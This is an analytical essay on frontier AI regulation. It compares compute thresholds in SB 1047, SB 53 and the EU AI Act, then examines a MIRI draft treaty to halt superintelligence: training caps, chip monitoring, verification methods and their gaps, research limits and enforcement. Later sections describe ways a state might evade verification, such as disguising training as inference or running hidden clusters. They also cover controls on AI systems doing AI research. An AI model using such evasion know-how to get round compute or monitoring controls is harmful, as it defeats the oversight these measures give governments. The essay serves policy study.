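The first objection is partly about shutdown, since a company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill answered that developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled, and that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Open-weight developers could therefore meet the shutdown requirement, but it did not cover the copies most open to misuse. For those copies, the only real safeguard was the developer's decision whether to publish the weights. Supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish any covered model after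 safety testing. That is true if the model remains safe after someone removes its safeguards. If it would become dangerous, the duty to take reasonable care might forbid publication altogether, which Meta feared and many supporters wanted.

Meta was also right that standards were missing. In 2024 there was no agreed test for whether a model could materially help someone make a biological weapon, and two competent evaluators might have disagreed. SB 1047 let each developer choose its own tests, as long as the protocol was specific enough for an outsider, such as an auditor, to check that the developer had followed it. But it might remain unclear whether the protocol was good enough until a court ruled on it. Courts handle many new technologies this way under negligence law, though this gives engineers less certainty than a numerical limit.

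In its first letter, in July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies liable if poor precautions led to a catastrophe, rather than police those precautions in advance. In August, Wiener replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. He also dropped a proposed new regulatory division and the penalties for perjury, and restricted the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Fortune (2024) reported that he did not accept everything the industry asked for. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. Google also proposed substantial amendments.

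OpenAI still opposed the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. He added that leaving the state would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. OpenAI objected to state regulation and to the bill's economic effects, which does not show that the bill was technically unworkable.

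Mowshowitz read SB 1047 clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047* and concluded that nobody would ever offer a better light-touch bill. The legislature passed the bill 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's main objection was to the threshold. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He called for rules that could adapt as the technology changed and that were based on evidence of where it was heading.

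The complaint that SB 1047 ignored where a model is deployed is weak, because a developer's choice of setting matters little if someone steals the weights or uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack. A state agency would also have revised the compute threshold every year, so the bill could have adapted. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

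The warning about smaller models was a better objection, and it also applies to SB 53, the law Newsom later signed. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but removed the agency's power to change it. It was more acceptable because it required much less of the companies above the threshold.

### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, that report first outlined the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. Disclosure is meant to give legislators enough evidence to write better rules later.

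SB 53 became lighter still in the legislature. According to a later California Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue level at which the heavier duties begin. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
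| Other tests | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Commission can add models below the line |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, safety protocol, annual audits | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Who can move the line | State agency, within limits | Legislature | Commission |
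| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | In force |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. "Large" frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally. According to National Law Review, the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to build in a shutdown capability or forbid them from releasing a dangerous model.

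The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

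In the United States, Congress had not overridden SB 53 by early December 2026. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The direction in Congress has since shifted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one of the three, the revised FRONTIER Act, would set a minimum federal standard.

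New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), recommended mandatory third-party oversight and state powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. The oversight and shutdown proposals closely resemble parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

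### Does compute do what legislators wanted from it?

Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training, large runs are hard to hide, and compute correlates with capability. The first reason still holds reasonably well for pretraining.

Later training makes the total less predictable. Under SB 53, the total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and updates it twice, using 2.5 × 10^25 each time. The second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model even though no single run reaches the threshold. This is a sensible way to count, but the developer may not know at the start how many updates it will make.

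SB 53 still leaves a gap when two companies share the training of a model, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. If each company stays below 10^26 operations, neither appears to qualify, even when the finished model is above it. The Commission's guidelines handle this better by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

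Large runs are hard to hide from a cloud company, which can see that a customer has rented 50,000 chips for months. The public usually has to infer a model's compute from prices, speeds and chip purchases, and those inferences can be badly wrong. In a LessWrong comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had used about 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format. After Anthropic published its figures, he halved his estimate of the chips involved. Part of the difficulty is that a law that counts operations treats 8-bit and 16-bit ones alike, but chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so someone who knows exactly how long a cluster ran but not which format it used can still get the count wrong by a factor of two.

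SB 53 also leaves developers to decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A regulator with access to a company's training records could check the training compute total fairly easily, but the law does not provide for routine inspection of those records.

Training compute correlates even less with capability when models come from different years or developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, which US government tests had found far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6 × N × D therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Weak safeguards matter more as a model's capabilities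 grow, though they do not prove that it can cause a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the shrinking reach of a fixed line

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, stayed below 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Radar Digital reports that he credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute had become an inadequate guide to a model's capabilities. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. They are therefore roughly comparable with the total that SB 53 uses, and the low numbers are not explained by the omission of a training stage.

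Earlier, in March 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a note by a writer who said Anthropic had told them that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. By that account, the model would have met neither the compute test nor the cost test in SB 1047. Kaplan's figures show that much of the frontier had still not crossed the compute line. Many could reasonably have expected it to cross soon, because Anthropic had also said that future models would be much bigger.

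The rate of algorithmic progress suggests how quickly a fixed line loses its reach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that puts AI models and tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. This allowed them to estimate how much less compute a given capability needs as methods improve. The answer was about six times less each year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the compute it needs after t years is:

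C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

A capability that initially takes 10^26 operations to train, California's threshold, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

SB 53's timetable for revision is slow by comparison. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. By the first deadline, 15 months after Newsom signed the law, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at signing would need only about 10^25. If the legislature then passed an amendment that took effect in January 2028, the compute needed for that capability would have fallen by a factor of 56 since 2025.

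These figures probably overstate how much small developers gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. So gains that companies measure on their largest runs may not fully carry over to runs one-thirtieth the size. The sixfold rate is also an average across past models, and progress over the next two years could be faster or slower.

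SB 53's coverage also changes less than one might infer from Kaplan's figures. The largest companies probably remain frontier developers, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to qualify. If Nesov is right about Anthropic's strongest models, the company already has such a model and would also face the heavier duties, because its revenue is far above $500 million. Nesov guesses that a model planned for 2027 will use around 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

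The larger gap concerns individual models, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model. The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. A company could therefore release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without a transparency report, even if the model outperforms every model the law covered a year earlier. Leading companies already publish safety reports voluntarily, so the public may lose little for now. The exemption matters more for a developer that has never trained a model above the line, since it has no obligations under SB 53 even if its models match the previous year's best.

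The legislative findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledge that models behind the frontier may eventually pose serious risks and need further legislation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for covering few companies, but says its definition of a frontier model needs improvement.

### Other ways to draw the line

Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the threshold by about 14% a month to keep covering models of the same capability. After two years it would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which takes around six million A100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. At a dollar per chip-hour, a training run costing about $6 million would bring a developer under the law. Many start-ups and some university groups could afford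 that, but they would find it much harder than Google does to pay for audits and legal advice.

The alternative is to keep moving the line to track the most advanced models. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to aim for this, with definitions that apply "at the frontier". This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, but each time the line rises, the law stops covering some older models that are no less dangerous than they were. A legislature has to decide whether to regulate a fixed level of danger or whichever developers are currently in the lead.

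The power to revise a threshold can also be too narrow to help. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figure from 2027, but according to the Assembly analysis, only new legislation could have altered the $100 million cost test. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million to train costs about $17 million a year later, even if chip prices stay the same. The cost test would have kept such a model outside the law however far the agency lowered the compute figure. The EU's arrangement is more flexible. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can update the threshold and add new benchmarks without full parliamentary approval. But a training run that a company planned as unregulated might be regulated by the time it ends.

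A law could instead apply to models with particular capabilities, such as finding serious software vulnerabilities or automating AI research. Capabilities are much closer to what legislators care about, and a rule based on them does not weaken as algorithms improve. But testing happens after at least some of the training, when the developer already has a model that someone could steal. Developers might also choose weak tests or put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because no set of tests covers dangers that nobody has thought of.

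The EU uses compute to identify models early, and also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold based on evidence that includes test results and number of users. The Commission could use this power on a model as efficient as DeepSeek's, but it would need staff who can evaluate such models quickly, and a provider can dispute the decision.

Company size is easier to check because accountants already audit revenue. SB 53's revenue test includes affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by moving its research into a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A new company with billions in investment and nothing on sale could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the duties for large developers. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses the same compute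 figure but also lists other signs of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff. A broad list misses fewer developers, but it can also include a large company whose own models are much less capable than the most advanced ones, so the initiative adds a separate test of frontier capability.

Research spending is perhaps the best single measure of a company's ability to advance the frontier, since it covers experiments and staff as well as the final training run. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, uses this measure. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill applies to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Using the lower compute figure as a supporting test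 makes an efficient leading company much less likely to escape the law. Regulators would have to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier research, and companies would have a reason to label them as something else. The law would also miss companies that copy frontier capabilities for much less money. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that requires a $1 billion training run today would require only a $28 million run, approximately, in two years.

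## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence development

The laws in force in California and the EU let developers train models of any size if they meet certain duties. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would ban large training runs worldwide. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

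They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft treaty as one example of an agreement to halt development. The draft leaves many definitions and inspection procedures to unwritten annexes. A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), included a hotline for AI emergencies, protection for whistleblowers and yearly review conferences.

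The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Engineers can check whether a project exceeds those limits, whereas the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence gave them nothing to check.

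### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement is meant to be global. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision and would by default refuse to sell them to non-members. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

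An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training runs and classify research. Its Director-General could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the whole Council approved it.

The consensus requirement is meant partly to stop governments from loosening the limits under short-term pressure. But it also lets either state block a tightening that the other thinks is urgent, and algorithmic progress could make frequent tightening necessary.

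### The caps on training

The draft sets three limits on training compute:

- **10^22 FLOP:** developers must report larger runs in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve them in writing.
- **10^23 FLOP:** the draft bans larger post-training runs, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- **10^24 FLOP:** the draft bans larger training runs of any kind, apart from exceptions that the Technical Body authorises for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

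Scher and colleagues use training compute as a stand-in for capability. They set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and because it left some room for algorithmic progress. The threshold is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The lower cap on post-training deals with the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them but could prevent large modifications. The reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless.

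Some details close loopholes in simpler compute rules. Switching to a less precise number format would not reduce the official count of operations, and a company that bought a finished model and trained it further would face the post-training cap. The draft does not specify whether several post-training runs on the same model count together. A developer might therefore try ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors would have to approve each one and could refuse.

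Inspectors would see the code and data before a run began and could approve only techniques on an official whitelist. The Technical Body could also demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The figures are somewhat out of date. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that the draft assumes, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods. At the sixfold rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, it is equivalent to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. The draft anticipates such drift, and negotiators would need to reconsider the caps before signing.

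### The limit on unmonitored chips

The draft requires states to place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility, because inspectors cannot enforce a training cap on chips they have not found.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100 chips per cluster to fit the training limits. If the chips use an 8-bit number format and run at half their peak speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but clusters below 100 chips are already hard to find.

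The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster and counts chips as one cluster if fast links connect them, even if they are in different buildings. These rules make it harder to divide a large cluster into nominally separate small ones.

Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into monitored facilities and use them remotely. States would have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. According to an appendix, however, authorities would find sites with over 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with over 1,000 by day 10 and those with over 100 by day 100, but would need two years to find the smallest. Two years seems more realistic than 120 days. Most AI chips are in large data centres, so most of the world's AI computing power would still come under monitoring early.

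New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual production to limit the overhang.

### How states would check each other

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each verification method would take to develop, assuming that a wealthy and technically skilled state was trying to cheat. The table gives their estimates for the main methods.

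| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and their owners | Purchases that an owner failed to declare | Smuggled chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and power lines | Small sites, and whether a site holds AI chips | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Undeclared sites | Under 1 year |
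| Chips that report their location | Chips moved elsewhere | Chips that are offline or imitate another chip | 2–4 years |
| Comparing power use with an approved baseline | A change in what the chips are doing | Cheating that began before the baseline | Under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | False records of chip use | Work on undeclared chips | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden operations | Cheating through a hidden flaw in the processor | 2–5 years |
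| Whistleblowers and interviews | Many kinds of secret project | Small teams that stay silent | Under 1 year |

To *locate the chips*, authorities would first compare chip and server makers' sales records with owners' declarations. Intelligence agencies could then look for sites that use unusual amounts of electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling. Data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips use as much power as a small city. Aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that none had been secretly converted into data centres. But 100 chips need only about 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

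Smuggling makes chips harder to trace through sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. American sales records would not show where those chips ended up.

*Inspecting declared data centres* is simpler. Inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still be counted until officials had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap and take it to a secret site.

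*Checking what the chips are doing* is harder, because training and inference use the same basic arithmetic. A state might disguise training as inference if this made the training only 20% slower, a slowdown it could easily tolerate. An inspector could make this harder by reading the code once while the chips did approved work and recording the chips' power use and network traffic. Later inspectors would only need to compare new readings with that baseline.

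Re-running a sample of declared work gives stronger evidence, but it requires a facility that both states trust with very sensitive code. Even honest records can be hard to reconcile with chip use, because developers often repeat calculations to save memory. Chips may perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a training run that is officially counted as 10^25, and a cheat could hide forbidden work in the difference.

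Scher and Thiergart recommend slow links between groups of chips, which could be ready in under a year, but training methods are coming to rely less on fast links. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the communication previously needed and little loss in performance.

A rough calculation suggests that strict limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips would still help. A group serving 100,000 tokens of text per second needs a link of less than one megabyte per second. Conventional training of a model with 100 billion parameters might require groups to exchange 200 gigabytes at each step, which would take more than two days over a link of one megabyte per second. Cutting the data exchanged a hundredfold would reduce this to about half an hour per step, which is still very slow for a run with many thousands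 of steps. But chips that serve images or video need much faster links, which might be fast enough for training.

The draft would require owners to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The agreement therefore does not depend on unfinished verification technology, but until that technology exists, the rule could force companies to shut down useful services.

The treaty would rely mainly on intelligence gathering and whistleblowers to uncover secret projects. States would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their nuclear treaties. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. Even a carefully hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it.

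States could also request up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one. Adopting that stronger rule would fix one of the draft's most serious weaknesses.

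### The compute pause button

The compute pause button, which Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in June 2025, would rely more than the MIRI draft on hardware that automatically blocks forbidden training. It includes many of the same registers, inspections and export controls, but adds several controls inside or beside the chips.

One proposed measure would cap the number of operations in a computing run. A secure processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The next chip would add its own operations and pass the receipt on. When the total reached the limit, the hardware would halt the run. Counting operations on each chip separately would be simpler but easier to evade, because a developer could split a large run into many small ones.

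Another is offline licensing, which lets a chip perform a set number of operations before its owner must request a new licence. A licence for 6 × 10^20 operations would last an H100 about a week at its top 16-bit speed. Governments could start a pause by refusing to renew licences, even for chips with no internet connection. Engineers could add this to existing chips within a year through firmware, but a capable state could probably tamper with it. Tamper-resistant versions would take several years.

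A third control, model locking, would keep a model's weights encrypted until an outside authority released a key. It could delay publication and discourage theft, but the company that trained the model could still misuse it internally.

The pause button would make a halt quicker to impose and less dependent on inspectors. But the strongest hardware might not be ready if a government wanted to pause in 2027. The proposal also doesn't restrict research, so its falling compute threshold would eventually cover small clusters and ordinary computers.

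### Why the draft restricts research

Suppose a cluster of 16 H100s is just small enough to be safe. If algorithms improve threefold a year, fewer than two H100s could do the same work after two years. If they improve sixfold a year, half an H100 would be enough. Regulators would then have to monitor machines that many small businesses and some individuals own. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They propose limits on research to avoid the need for it.

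They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. An agreement could lower its limits on a schedule to keep up with steady improvement, but a jump of that size might come without warning, and a different approach to AI might need very little compute.

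The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs.

A division of the Technical Body would classify restricted work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

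Governments and scientists have restricted research before. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, and biologists agreed in 1975 not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But neither precedent is a close match for AI, because AI methods are already widely known and the same method can often improve both a medical system and a general chatbot.

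This makes the boundary hard to draw. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train a scan-reading model with half the usual data. Its application is permitted, but the method might also improve language models. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it "significantly" increases general capabilities, so this part of the draft is underspecified. The Technical Body could issue guidance and answer researchers' questions, but many people might avoid legitimate work while waiting for a reply.

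### How inspectors could verify the research limits

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying research limits. He considers violations by a secret state project, a known AI company, and academics or other small groups working on their own.

For known companies, he favours automated checks. An AI system could review a company's code and experiment logs and show inspectors only possible violations. Auditors could work full-time inside the company, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Companies might also register sensitive projects in advance and have several employees certify that no banned research was under way. The certificates would be inexpensive but would do little to stop a determined cheat.

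Secret projects are harder to detect because developing new methods often takes little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that found developers had needed less than the capacity of eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations. The treaty would allow unmonitored clusters twice that size, so a small group could legally own enough hardware to repeat much of that work.

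A group that secretly discovered new methods would still have trouble using them in a large model, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales. Inspectors could also review the code for every large run on monitored chips and reject unfamiliar methods. These reviews would stop the group from using the biggest declared data centres to exploit its discoveries, though they would not prevent the discoveries themselves.

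The small number of experts also helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people may be critical to frontier development. States could interview them and monitor where they work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would fall to about 1–12% a year, which would keep compute limits useful for much longer. But his estimate is speculative, and the remaining researchers might be unusually productive.

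AI systems that can do research would undermine this plan. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human experts, but anyone with the weights can copy a capable model and run it on relatively few chips. Scher suggests monitoring what models do on declared chips, allowing those chips to run only approved models, and preventing developers from training models that are too good at AI research. His example is a rule that would limit programming material to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe.

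This differs significantly from the 2025 draft, which concentrated on training because it was not obvious that existing models could make much progress towards superintelligence themselves. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research when any agreement took effect. A treaty signed now would therefore need stricter controls on inference than the original authors had hoped.

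Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban. This makes the mechanisms hard to judge, because some definitions would be far easier to enforce than others. Inspectors could verify a ban on all new training much more easily than a ban on ideas that "significantly" improve general capabilities. The paper provides useful verification tools, but negotiators would still have to define the banned research.

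### Enforcement and the staged route

A state that suspected a violation would first ask the accused state for an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. If this did not resolve the matter, the Council could gather evidence or order an inspection. If it found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

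Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The draft describes them as a last resort after measures such as sanctions and visa bans, except in emergencies. A state that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The state would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action.

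Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will to sign all this today. They sketch six stages as one possible route:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and promise not to launch the first AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure communications, exchange confidential information about data centres and notify each other of major training runs.
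3. They negotiate the limits and test verification methods.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world builds superintelligence using the solutions they find.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened, because they would give inspectors practice and help governments locate the chips. But according to the paper, some advances in the meantime could make verification impossible.

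### Objections to the treaty

Critics have warned that the institutions needed to enforce a pause could enable tyranny. Under this draft, governments would track researchers' jobs, inspect private data centres and punish people for publishing ideas. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger, but argue that the current race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards.

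Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and concentrate power in a few hands. Someone who doubts either prediction has much less reason to accept the monitoring. The safeguards would also depend on domestic institutions, which are weak in some of the countries that would have to join. Scher concedes that governments could misuse verification for political repression, but notes that whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk than surveillance of researchers.

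The draft treaty would have little effect on most people's computing, since few own 16 H100s and companies could keep offering existing AI models. But it counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, including those used for science or military work. It provides for less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, which might protect secrets but could also make cheating easier there.

States outside the agreement would face broader restrictions. Members would need authorisation to sell them any chip made with technology at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre process, even if it was not for AI. That includes the main processors in most modern phones and laptops. The Technical Body could approve those sales routinely, but a dispute over AI could still disrupt trade in everyday electronics. A rule covering only chips with a realistic use in AI would do less damage.

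The most serious technical objection is probably that states could run covert projects. The table shows how long a secret site would take to reach the treaty's cap and California's threshold under the draft's assumptions about chip speed.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
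| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A site small enough to escape detection could exceed the cap within months, but would need decades to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The low cap therefore gives inspectors a margin for error, which is smaller if a dangerous model needs less compute. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that such a model may need less than many people assumed. If 10^25 FLOP is enough, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could train one in about four months, and several hidden sites working together could do it faster.

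Scher and colleagues concede that verification might miss some secret projects, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They considered destroying existing chips, which could force a cheating state to spend a decade or more rebuilding its infrastructure. They decided against it because they think strong monitoring would be enough and because people would lose the benefits of current AI. If monitoring proved weaker than they hope, destroying the chips would be the obvious alternative.

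Enforcing the treaty by force raises the risk of war. The authors reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and that stating the rules openly would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Abecassis, a co-author, has since presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition, comparing it to alliances between former enemies facing an urgent common threat.

The draft's examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. In each case, stronger states attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the examples give little guidance on what would happen if the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, or China an American one. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but a nuclear-armed state under attack might not agree that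 it was justified. The Council could not settle the dispute, because both states would have a veto.

The threat of force might therefore deter smaller states but do much less to restrain the two most important members. If one of them caught the other cheating, it would probably be more likely to resume its own AI development than to start a war, and the agreement would collapse.

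## How long a pause between rival states could last

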